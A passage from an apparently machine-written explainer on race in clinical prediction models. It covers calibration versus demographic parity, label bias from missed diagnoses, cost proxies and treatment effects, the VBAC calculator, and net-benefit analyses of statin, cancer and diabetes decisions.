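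| Threshold needed to screen 85% | about 2.5% | about 1% |
| Diabetes cases missed at a 1.5% threshold | under 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Threshold needed to miss 0.7% of cases | 2.5% | 0.9% |

If the clinic screened every group at the same rate, it would screen a White patient with a 1.2% risk but not an Asian patient with a 2.4% risk. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that equal screening rates would harm people in every group. Diabetes screening isn't scarce, so turning away the Asian patient would not free a place for someone who needed it more.

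Their figures also suggest that equal rates would do modest harm, and less harm to Asian patients than the race-blind model. Equal rates would leave out about 8% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit (93% minus 85%), compared with nearly 14% under the blind model. Both policies would screen about 9% of White patients unnecessarily. Equal rates would leave out the Asian patients closest to the threshold, so a 2.5% threshold misses only 0.7% of Asian patients with diabetes. But this version of parity uses race both to estimate each patient's risk and to set the threshold.

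Equal shares have more appeal when a benefit is scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a $10,000 budget for rides to court in a city where Black residents lived further from the courthouse and so cost more to transport. Allocating the rides to maximise court appearances produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produced 710 extra appearances. When the researchers offered a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19% chose the most efficient option, which suggests that many people will accept a slightly smaller total benefit for a more even distribution. People running a health programme with too few places could face the same choice, but they could reserve places for each group without changing anyone's predicted risk.

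### When equal predictions could be closer to the truth

The conflict between parity and calibration concerns recorded events. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know, which they call the construct, from what someone has observed. For a heart-risk model, the construct is whether a patient has a heart attack, and the observation is whether a hospital records one. Nobody can see the construct directly, so a developer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

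- "What you see is what you get" means that the observations reflect the construct accurately. A difference between groups in the records is then a real difference.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups are essentially the same in the construct. A difference in the records then comes from how people collected them.

The choice can reverse which predictions are more accurate. Suppose group A has 800 patients and a true event rate of 10%, all of it recorded. Group B has 200 patients and a recorded rate of 6%, so the overall recorded rate is 9.2%. The developer can match each group's records or give both groups an average of 9.2%. These are group B's E/O ratios, measured against the events that really happened:

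| True event rate in group B | Predictions match the records (6%) | Equal predictions (9.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, so the records are right | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 10%, so the groups are equal | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 15%, so group B has the higher risk | 0.40 | 0.61 |

If the groups truly have equal risk, predictions that match the records underestimate group B's risk by 40%. Equal predictions remove most of that error, but they are still 8% too low for both groups because unrecorded events lower the overall recorded rate. If the records are right, equal predictions overestimate group B's risk by half. In the last row, equal predictions are more accurate than predictions that match the records but still far too low.

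Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use the same two assumptions to explain why people choose different fairness tests. They object to a model that "amplifies" disparity by flagging shares of each group that differ by more than the groups' true event rates. If the true event rates are equal, any gap in flags amplifies disparity, so only demographic parity prevents it. If the records are accurate, equal error rates are enough, because the gap in flags then equals the gap in true event rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, and that difference cannot exceed 1.

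A model can have equal PPVs across groups and still greatly amplify the difference in their event rates. In the table of 4,000 patients from each group, the model flags 28% of group A and 54% of group B, a gap of 26 percentage points, although the event rates differ by less than 6. This amplification is a weaker objection in medicine than in a courtroom, because a clinic that offers a cheap test to anyone with a modest risk will flag many more people than have the disease. A small gap in risk can then properly produce a large gap in testing.

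Yeom and Tschantz think both assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. They propose a range of positions between the two assumptions, with a number representing how biased the records are. They also treat a failed parity test as a reason to investigate the model and its data. They warn that forcing the model to pass could hide the cause of the failure.

There is some mathematical support for using fairness constraints to repair biased data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume that two groups have the same true rate of positive cases, but that many of the positive cases in one group are missing or wrongly labelled as negative. Suppose the best possible rule would flag 90 people in that group, 60 of whom have the disease. If two-thirds of those 60 cases are missing from the data, 20 cases remain alongside 30 healthy people, so a program that minimises errors on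 these data will flag none of them.

Blum and Stangl prove that requiring equal true positive rates recovers the best rule under a wide range of such biases, provided the unaffected group is large enough and the outcome is not too unpredictable. This works because cases go missing at random in their model, so the best rule still catches the same share of those that remain. Demographic parity recovers the best rule under narrower conditions. When cases disappear from the data, the best rule flags a smaller share of the people left in that group, so it appears to violate parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) shows how strong the bias can be before parity stops recovering the best rule.

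These proofs give limited support to equal risk predictions. They concern yes-or-no rules that minimise the number of errors, which means flagging people whose risk is above 50%, far higher than the thresholds for statins or diabetes screening. Hospitals also don't miss cases at random, since a mild case in someone who rarely sees a doctor is easier to overlook. And Blum and Stangl assume that the true rates are equal, which is the point in dispute.

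Each assumption needs its own evidence. To trust the records, a researcher needs evidence that they capture the outcome equally well in every group, ideally from a measurement that doesn't depend on who gets care. The diabetes survey had such a measurement because it gave all participants a blood test. To assume equal rates, a researcher needs an estimate of the true rates that is precise enough to rule out a difference that would matter to treatment. Outside medicine, Blum and Stangl point to some offences for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups that commit them about equally often. Showing that records are unreliable isn't enough to justify assuming equal rates, because the errors could be hiding a larger gap instead of creating a false one.

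Equal true risk looks implausible in the cases where race-blind models make their largest errors. In the mammography study, all of the women were screened regularly, and the recorded rate of advanced breast cancer was about twice as high in Black women as in White women. For the true rates to be equal, the registries would have to be missing about half of the advanced cancers in White women, or recording many false cases in Black women. If they miss more cases in Black women, the true gap is wider than the recorded one. The argument for equal predictions is stronger when the group with worse access to care has the lower recorded rate.

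Friedler and colleagues also give "we're all equal" a second reading, in which the groups do differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. Their example is a university that disregards the effect of an applicant's neighbourhood school. This reading is a judgement about what people deserve, so medical data can't confirm or refute it. It doesn't work well for risk estimates. A woman may have had no choice about living beside a busy road, but the road still raises her risk of a heart attack, and if a prediction leaves out that effect, she might not be offered a statin.

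## When do recorded outcomes themselves mislead about a group's risk?

A calibration check compares predictions with records, so a model can pass it in every racial group and still be wrong about who is ill. Doctors may miss cases. The developer may have trained the model to predict a substitute for illness, such as cost. Treatment may have prevented some of the events, or the outcome may itself be a clinician's decision. The data have label bias if any of these makes the records a less accurate measure of the outcome of interest in one group than in another (a "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict). Ladin and colleagues warn that the usual performance measures cannot detect label bias, since they rely on the same records.

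### Missed cases

Suppose that 12% of people in each of two equally large groups have a disease. Doctors record 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% in group B, whose members see a doctor less often. Suppose also that a model's other inputs don't differ between the groups.

| | True risk | Recorded rate | Race-blind prediction | Race-aware prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12% | 10.8% | 9% | 10.8% |
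| Group B | 12% | 7.2% | 9% | 7.2% |

Compared with recorded outcomes, the race-blind model underestimates group A's risk (an E/O ratio of 0.83) and overestimates group B's (1.25). It actually underestimates both groups' true risk by a quarter. Adding race brings both ratios based on recorded outcomes to 1, but it moves group B's prediction from 3 percentage points below the true risk to 4.8 points below. If a clinic treated everyone with a predicted risk above 8%, this change would end treatment for group B.

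Adding an input to a model can make its predictions of the true outcome worse on average, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. This happens when, among people who are alike on the existing inputs, the new input goes with a higher recorded rate but a lower true rate, or the reverse. (The proof requires predictions to be linear in the new input, which is always so for a yes-or-no input such as membership of group B.) Predictions also get worse when the new input is related to the recorded outcome but not to the true one, like race in the example. Adding race there increases the average squared distance from the true risk from 9 to 12.2 squared percentage points, even though group A's predictions improve.

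Errors in the records don't always have this effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that extra inputs still help when the errors are random and unrelated to any input. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* adds that random errors make a model look less accurate than it is, because some of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the records.

Under-recording can also hide a real difference. In the next table, group A stays as before and group B's true risk rises.

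| True risk in group B | Recorded rate in group B | Race-blind prediction | Race-aware prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 18% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 24% | 14.4% | 12.6% | 14.4% |

If the true disease rate in group B is 15%, it is higher than group A's, but the recorded rate is lower, so adding race makes the predictions for group B worse. At 18%, the recorded rates are equal, so the model without race looks perfectly calibrated even though disease is 50% more common in group B. Above 18%, adding race brings the predictions for group B closer to the truth, but they are still far too low. Knowing that doctors miss more cases in one group is therefore not enough to decide whether the model should include race.

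Cases go missing from records in several ways. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes a problem identified by Chang and colleagues, in which a dataset lists untested patients as not having the disease, so groups that are tested less appear healthier. Cases can also go missing when researchers lose contact with patients. Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, reviewed 690 tools on MDCalc, a popular website of medical calculators, and found that 177 defined their outcome partly through follow-up after the first visit. For 70 of those, researchers had to reach at least some patients by telephone or in person, which is harder with people who lack transport or a reliable phone. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, for instance, left out patients they couldn't reach. Obra and colleagues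 call this a potential bias because they did not test whether any of the tools worked less well for particular groups.

Old race corrections can also affect recorded outcomes. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) argue in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that deleting race from a model is not enough when past corrections have already shaped its data. For example, the race factor in the old kidney equation raised a Black patient's recorded estimate from 55 to 64, above the usual cut-off of 60. A White patient with the same unadjusted estimate had 55 on file and might have been diagnosed with kidney disease. A model trained on those diagnoses would learn from a label that meant different things in the two groups, whether or not it used race.

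### A real difference with an unjust cause

Suppose doctors record 90% of cases in both groups, but the disease affects 12% of group A and 18% of group B, because more of group B's members live beside busy roads or went years without treatment for high blood pressure. The recorded rates are then 10.8% and 16.2%. A race-blind model predicts 13.5% for everyone, and adding race raises group B's prediction to 16.2%, closer to the true 18%.

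A model should exclude a recorded difference in illness between groups only when missed cases created it. If group B really is ill more often, the model should reflect that difference, however unfair its cause, even though people describe both situations as bias in the data.

The direction of a gap in recorded rates can help show whether missed diagnoses explain it. Ladin and colleagues point out that doctors tend to under-diagnose disadvantaged groups and over-diagnose affluent ones, yet minority groups have higher recorded rates of diabetes and some cancers, including colon, prostate and lung cancer. As with advanced breast cancer, missed diagnoses would shrink these gaps, so they can't explain them. This is a good argument wherever doctors do under-diagnose the disadvantaged group more, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the true gap.

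### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of label bias involved a model that did not use race and was well calibrated for the outcome it predicted. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. They apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs and health.

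The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%), but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients.

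Both findings hold because the hospital and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more conditions than White patients but only 12% higher costs. Everyone had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, such as transport, time off work, distrust, and discrimination by doctors. Spending on Black patients was also lower for specialists and planned surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

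Adding race to the cost model would hardly have helped. At a given score, Black patients' costs were only 3–4% higher, so including race would have raised their predictions by about that much, far too little to offset a 26% difference in illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get that figure they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used each patient's actual conditions, which no algorithm knows in advance. A better guide to what a developer could achieve is their second experiment, in which they trained three race-blind models on different outcomes and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions:

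| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome the model predicted nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, without adding race as an input. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. After the manufacturer and the researchers changed the model to predict an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

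Predicting cost was understandable, because the programme aimed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because it counts only diagnosed conditions. If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, the true gap in health is wider than the study reports.

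Later work found similar patterns. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey*, found racial bias in the health indicators of a nationally representative survey and showed that care-management models trained on the survey inherit the bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared how readily a model could learn from Black and White patients' data. Among high-risk patients, this differed clearly between the groups when the outcome was cost, but not detectably when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed with both outcomes, so using chronic conditions instead of cost did not remove every difference.

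Researchers disagree about how much the inputs matter when the label is biased. Manski quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, in which Obermeyer and others tell developers to concentrate on the outcome, because a model trained to predict a biased substitute will be biased whatever its inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues accept that a better outcome is the most direct remedy, but show that the choice of inputs can reduce or increase the bias. Using a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data, they trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and another from the 128 that remained after removing demographic details and past spending. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic conditions at every programme size, and it enrolled more Black patients. Because they dropped all 22 inputs at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from leaving out race.

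### Treatment that prevents the event

Suppose that 12% of people in each group would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years without a statin, and that the drug prevents a quarter of these events in people who take it. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B take it, regardless of their risk, the observed rates will be 9.6% and 10.8%. A model that correctly estimates untreated risk will seem to overestimate risk by 25% in group A and by 11% in group B.

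A race-aware model fitted to these outcomes would predict a higher risk for group B. A hospital could correctly use those predictions to forecast how many heart attacks it will have to treat. But a doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the risk without the drug, which is 12% in both groups, so the predictions would be wrong for that decision.

To find miscalibrated subgroups, Neher and Wolfson therefore compare predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. The estimate combines two models. One predicts outcomes from the experience of untreated patients, and the other predicts who gets treated, so that untreated patients who resemble treated ones can count for more. The estimate is sound if either model is correct, provided the records contain the reasons for treatment. If doctors prescribe statins because of a family history that nobody wrote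 down, the untreated patients are at lower risk than their records suggest, and the method will underestimate everyone's untreated risk.

Treatment can also distort a substitute outcome, such as cost used in place of need. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the Obermeyer data and found that the relationship between high cost and high need differed between patients in the care programme and those outside it. A likely reason is that the programme generates appointments and tests, so its members' care costs more than that of equally ill people who aren't enrolled.

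### Outcomes that clinicians decide

Some recorded outcomes are decisions about patients. *Bias in medical AI* lists diagnosis, readmission and length of stay among common prediction targets, and notes that an outcome such as a diagnosis can reflect one clinician's subjective judgement.

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* examined a model that predicts which emergency patients doctors will admit. With race included, the model identified a smaller share of the Black and Hispanic patients whom doctors admitted, and the paper warns that this could lead to missed or delayed admissions. The predictions for these patients may be lower because they needed a bed less often than White patients with similar readings, or because doctors admitted them less often when they needed one just as much. Admission records fit both explanations, so a hospital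 can't determine which is right by checking calibration against them.

### The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can schedule another or try for a vaginal birth. Both can be safe, and doctors traditionally told patients that 60% to 90% of attempts at vaginal birth succeed. In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, a research group supported by the US National Institutes of Health, published a formula that estimates each woman's chance of success. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* lists the formula's inputs as age, body mass index, earlier vaginal births, the reason for the previous caesarean, and race and ethnicity.

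*Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Black and Hispanic women scored 5 to 15 percentage points lower on average than White women with identical clinical histories. The network found that, among women who scored below 60%, those who attempted labour had twice the complications of those who scheduled a caesarean. Some practices turned this finding into a rule. A doctor told the interviewers that at one practice, women who scored under 63% had a caesarean. A White woman with a score of 70% could attempt labour there, but a Black woman with the same history would have scored roughly 55% to 65% and might have been refused. One patient, who had a Hispanic mother and a White father, scored 56% as White and 40% as Hispanic, and her doctor suggested entering her as White.

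A rule like this removes the evidence that could correct the calculator, because hospitals can observe the success rate only among women who attempt labour. Another patient, a Black woman, scored 12% and had a vaginal birth after her obstetrician supported her choice. One birth can't show that her score was wrong, since a correct score of 12% means that about one in eight such women succeeds. But if a hospital refuses to let any woman with that score attempt labour, it can't find out whether the true rate is one in eight or one in two.

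The prediction could also influence the birth itself, since a labour often ends in a caesarean because a clinician decides to stop waiting. American institutions' caesarean rates range from 4% to 70%, which *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Cesarean Birth Trends in the United States* takes as a sign that structural factors affect who has the operation. Suppose that 70% of women in each of two groups, A and B, would give birth vaginally if staff waited long enough, but that low scores lead staff to operate early on one in seven of these women in group B. The records would show success rates of 70% for group A and 60% for group B. They would appear to confirm the calculator's lower predictions for group B, and a new version fitted to these births would repeat those predictions. Chakradeo and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as a general danger of clinical algorithms.

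How far this happened is uncertain. The calculator can't have caused the racial difference in the births used to build it, because those births came first, but clinicians' own expectations could have had the same effect. Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites and show convincingly how some doctors steered women towards surgery. They also state that the calculator led to fewer attempts among minority patients, but they had no comparison group to measure that.

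The network published a version of the calculator without race in 2021. Adjei, McMillan and colleagues tested it at an urban medical centre and supported its use in *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*. Rubashkin (2022) nevertheless argues that the calculator's use has never been race neutral. Any test of the new version still relies on outcomes among women who attempted labour, and decisions made in the delivery room affect those outcomes. If the new version overestimated Black women's chance of success, researchers would need to know why those labours ended in surgery before concluding that the calculator was at fault.

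The answer matters medically. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that severe complications were more common after planned repeat caesareans than after vaginal births among Black and Latinx patients, but not among White patients. However, this comparison makes attempting labour look safer than it is, because it leaves out attempts that end in an unplanned caesarean. Black women who had an unplanned caesarean were the most likely of all to have severe complications.

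### Checking whether the records are wrong

The most convincing check is to measure everyone, as the diabetes survey did. Obermeyer and colleagues came close by using laboratory results and vital signs. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 points higher, long-term blood sugar 0.6 percentage points higher, and worse kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. These results make it hard to argue that doctors had merely recorded more diagnoses for Black patients. But a hospital has laboratory results only for patients who were tested, and instruments can also be biased. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, fingertip blood-oxygen monitors whose accuracy varies across racial groups because of differences in skin.

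Testing rates can reveal missed cases when no universal measurement exists. Here is how the missed cases in the first example might have arisen, for 1,000 people in each group and a test that makes no mistakes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 600 | 300 |
| Cases found | 108 | 72 |
| Share of tests that were positive | 18% | 24% |
| Cases among the untested | 12 of 400 (3%) | 48 of 700 (6.9%) |

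A hospital can see every row of the table except the bottom one. Less testing combined with a higher share of positive results suggests that doctors waited for stronger signs of illness in group B. This isn't proof, because the disease might be easier to recognise in that group, which would leave few cases among the untested. To find out, the hospital could test a random sample of untested people. If it tested 200 from each group, it would expect about 6 cases in group A and 14 in group B. Chance could still explain that difference, so a larger sample would be better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this approach when measuring the true outcome in everyone is too expensive. A sample too small to train a model can still be large enough to compare models.

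Deaths are harder to miss than diagnoses. If a quarter of the people with the disease die of it, each group in the example has 30 deaths, which is 28% of the recorded cases in group A and 42% in group B. The higher share in group B could mean that doctors missed cases there, but it could also mean that they treated the recorded cases badly. The stage of disease at diagnosis helps distinguish these explanations. If group B's cases are mostly advanced when doctors find them, late detection is likely, although a faster-growing form of the disease would look the same. Over-diagnosis produces many early cases in the more heavily tested group without a matching excess of deaths.

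In a chart review, clinicians reread patients' notes and judge whether each patient had the disease, ideally without knowing the patient's race. They can find cases that a doctor described but never coded, and codes that the notes don't support, but not illnesses that nobody looked for. They may also adopt the original doctor's assumptions. Hiding the race field doesn't fully prevent this, because redacted notes can still differ detectably between groups.

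When none of these checks is possible, researchers can calculate how bad the records would have to be to change the conclusion. If nobody healthy has a diagnosis on file, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by the share of cases that doctors detect. With 7.2% recorded in group B, and group A's true risk at 12%, the possibilities include:

| Share of group B's cases detected | Implied true risk in group B |
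|---|---|
| 90% | 8.0% |
| 75% | 9.6% |
| 60% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 14.4% |

Under-detection explains the whole difference only if the ratio of the two groups' detection rates equals the ratio of their recorded rates, which is two-thirds in this example. In the Kaiser Permanente study of colorectal cancer, the recorded recurrence rates were 13.8% for Black patients and 9.5% for White patients. The true rates could be equal only if doctors detected recurrences in White patients 69% as often as in Black patients.

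False diagnoses complicate the calculation. If *r* is the recorded rate, *d* the share of true cases detected and *f* the share of healthy people wrongly recorded as ill, then:

true rate = (*r* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

If 2% of healthy people in each group are wrongly recorded as having the condition, and detection rates are 90% in group A and 60% in group B, the implied true risks are no longer equal: 10.0% in group A and 9.0% in group B. Using a single detection rate for each group is also a simplification, because severe cases tend to be detected more often than mild ones.

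Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to criminal offending, whose true rate nobody can observe. Using 25,918 felony arrests, they simulated later offences under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood affects crime. Including neighbourhood in the model improved its predictions of offending under some assumptions and worsened them under others. Such an analysis shows which assumption the decision depends on, but other evidence is needed to narrow the range of plausible assumptions. For instance, if random testing put group B's detection rate between 55% and 65%, and false diagnoses were negligible, its true risk would lie between 11.1% and 13.1%. Both models' estimates would then be too low, and the race-aware model's 7.2% would be further off than the race-blind model's 9%.

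## Does miscalibration change who is treated and who benefits?

Even when the recorded outcomes are accurate, miscalibration changes a patient's care only if it puts the predicted risk on the wrong side of a decision threshold. Few patients are close enough to a threshold for that to happen, and for most of them, treatment and no treatment are nearly equally good options. Leaving race out of a model therefore often does little harm on average. The harm can be much greater in one group, or where there are too few treatments for everyone who would benefit.

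### The cost of a wrong decision

Suppose that treatment has a benefit of 1 for a patient who would otherwise have the event and no benefit for anyone else. Suppose also that it has a cost *c* for everybody, which covers side effects, money and time. For a patient with a true risk of *r*, the expected gain from treatment is:

*r* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *r*) × (−*c*) = *r* − *c*

The decision threshold *t* is supposed to be the risk at which the benefit of treatment equals its burden, *c*. Treating a patient with risk *r* gains *r* − *c*. This gain is zero at the threshold, so *c* must equal *t*, and the gain is *r* − *t*. At a threshold of 7%, treating 100 patients who each have an 8% risk gains 1 unit, because eight of them benefit and the total burden of the 100 treatments is 7 units. Treating 100 patients who each have a 30% risk gains 23 units.

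The net benefit is the sum of these gains over all treated patients. Many studies divide the sum by 1 − *t*, so that each correct treatment counts as 1 and each unnecessary one as −*t*/(1 − *t*). This changes the units but not which model has the higher net benefit.

In the two-group example, the race-blind model predicts a risk of 5.43% for everyone with normal blood pressure and 12% for everyone with high blood pressure. A clinic using it with a 7% treatment threshold would not treat the 100 people in group B who have normal blood pressure and a true risk of 8%. The clinic would gain 15 units of net benefit per 1,000 people, compared with 16 under the race-aware model. So although the race-blind model underestimates group B's risk by 27%, it loses only 6% of the possible benefit, and that loss falls entirely on group B.

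The same predictions can do more harm or none at all, depending on the threshold:

| Threshold | Who gets treatment under the blind model | Wrong decisions | Net benefit lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Everyone | None | 0 |
| 7% | People with high blood pressure | 100 in group B go untreated at a risk of 8% | 1 |
| 9% | People with high blood pressure | None | 0 |
| 11% | People with high blood pressure | 200 in group A get treatment at a risk of 10% | 2 |
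| 14% | Nobody | 100 in group B go untreated at a risk of 16% | 2 |

In a real population, risks are spread more smoothly, and the loss grows faster than the error. Suppose there are 100 patients for each percentage point of risk around the threshold. If a model underestimates everyone's risk by 1 point, 100 patients miss a treatment worth having, at an average loss of half a point each, or 0.5 units. If it underestimates by 2 points, 200 patients miss out at an average loss of 1 point each, or 2 units, which is four times the loss for twice the error.

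Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using a model is better than treating everyone if the event rate among the patients it leaves untreated is below the treatment threshold. In the example, that rate is 5.43% overall, below the 7% threshold, so using the blind model is better than treating everyone. But the rate in group B is 8%, so group B would do better if the clinic treated all of its members. Similarly, in the Kaiser Permanente study of colorectal cancer, monitoring all Hispanic patients was better than using any of the models.

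### Three diseases in American adults

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to three models that use race. For heart disease and breast cancer, the researchers used the national survey that supplied the diabetes data, and for lung cancer, a screening trial of about 54,000 people. They couldn't refit the models without race, so they averaged the race-aware risks across races for each set of other characteristics. This gives the best possible race-blind prediction if the race-aware model is right.

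| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% over ten years | 1.67% over five years | 2.0% over five years |
| Patients with the same recommendation either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit per 10,000 without race | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit per 10,000 with race | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
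| Group that gained most | Black | Asian | Hispanic |

The race-blind predictions were clearly miscalibrated. For example, they underestimated Black patients' risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risk of both cancers studied. Yet adding race raised net benefit by at most 17 per 10,000 in any group.

Adding race changed about 200 statin decisions per 10,000 people and gained 2.0 units, or 0.01 per changed decision. The affected patients' risks were therefore close to the threshold, about 1 percentage point away on average. For lung cancer, the distance was about a third of a percentage point.

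A unit for statins is also worth less than preventing one heart attack, because the drug doesn't prevent every heart attack among the people who take it. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a moderate dose prevents 27.5% of heart attacks and strokes. At that rate, 2.0 units are worth about as much as preventing half a heart attack or stroke per 10,000 people with none of the drawbacks of treatment. Coots and colleagues point out that the total across a whole country would still be considerable.

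They also checked whether the race-blind models missed younger patients, who have more years to gain. The ages of correctly selected patients were nearly the same across versions, so counting years of life would not change the result much.

Some of the data were rough. The survey doesn't ask about relatives with breast cancer, so the researchers assigned a family history at random, at rates that differed by race. About 90% of the people in the lung cancer trial were White, so the researchers gave the others more weight to match the American population. Leaving race out of a model with fewer inputs can change more decisions, as it did in the diabetes screening example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues.

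### If the older heart-risk equations are wrong

Coots and colleagues assumed that the race-aware models gave correct risks. There are two reasons to doubt this assumption for the Pooled Cohort Equations, the model they used for cardiovascular disease.

The first is that these equations have separate versions only for Black and White patients, and doctors apply the White version to everyone else. The calculation therefore gives an Asian patient the same "true" risk as a White patient with the same readings, even though the race-free PREVENT equations overestimate risk in Asian adults and underestimate it in White adults in Southern California. The gain of 2.0 reflects only the difference between Black patients and everyone else.

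The equations also overestimate risk, as both Yan and colleagues and the study of American veterans found. Among the veterans, observed risk rose only about half as fast as predicted risk.

To see what this does to the result, take two patients close to the 7.5% threshold. A Black patient has a predicted risk of 7% without race and 8% with it, so adding race gets her a statin. A White patient has 8% without race and 7% with it, so adding race takes his statin away. This is the net benefit of adding race, per 100 patients like each of them:

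| | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Race-aware risks are right, and statins are worthwhile above 7.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| True risks are half as high, and statins are worthwhile above 7.5% | −3.5 | +4.0 |
| True risks are half as high, and statins are worthwhile above 3% | +1.0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, adding race harms the Black patient by giving her a drug that isn't worth taking at her true risk of 4%. In the third row, she gains twice as much as Coots and colleagues would calculate, and the White patient loses a drug that would have benefited him.

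The third row is closest to current American guidance. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 guideline, which recommended statins above a ten-year risk of 7.5%. According to a summary in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), trials show that statins do more good than harm once the ten-year event rate reaches 3%, and PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the older equations. A patient with an old estimate of 7.5% would therefore have a new one of roughly 4%, which is already above that 3% rate. The argument that treatment makes little net difference to patients near the threshold holds only if the threshold is set where benefits and harms balance.

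So the estimate of 2.0 for cardiovascular disease isn't reliable, and the correct figure could be higher or lower. The finding that most recommendations stay the same is more reliable, because it depends on how many patients have predictions near the threshold. But the new guideline has cut-offs at 3%, 5% and 10%, and Coots and colleagues note that using several cut-offs could increase the number of patients whose recommendation changes.

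PREVENT's errors for heart attack and stroke are large enough to put some patients on the wrong side of these cut-offs. Yan and colleagues found calibration slopes of 1.21 for Black patients, 1.08 for White patients, 1.03 for Hispanic patients and 0.86 for Asian patients. If the errors are proportional to predicted risk, a prediction of 2.7% corresponds to an actual rate of about 3.3% in Black patients, which is above the 3% cut-off, and about 2.3% in Asian patients, which is below it.

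### Diabetes prevention in Britain

A population average can hide a much larger effect in a small group. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) used models to predict which of 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large British research database, would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. They assumed that doctors would refer anyone with a predicted risk above 15% to a diet and exercise programme that prevents 58% of cases.

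Ordinary net benefit is awkward for comparing groups. If doctors refer nobody, it is zero in every group, even though the group with the most diabetes suffers most. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore added each group's starting position:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − *π* + *λ* × [TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*)]/*N*

Here *π* is the share of the group who develop the disease without treatment and *λ* is the share of cases that treatment prevents. TP and FP are the numbers of people referred who would and would not have developed it, and *N* is the size of the group. A group in which nobody develops the disease, and nobody has unnecessary treatment, scores 1. These are the scores multiplied by 10,000:

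| | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
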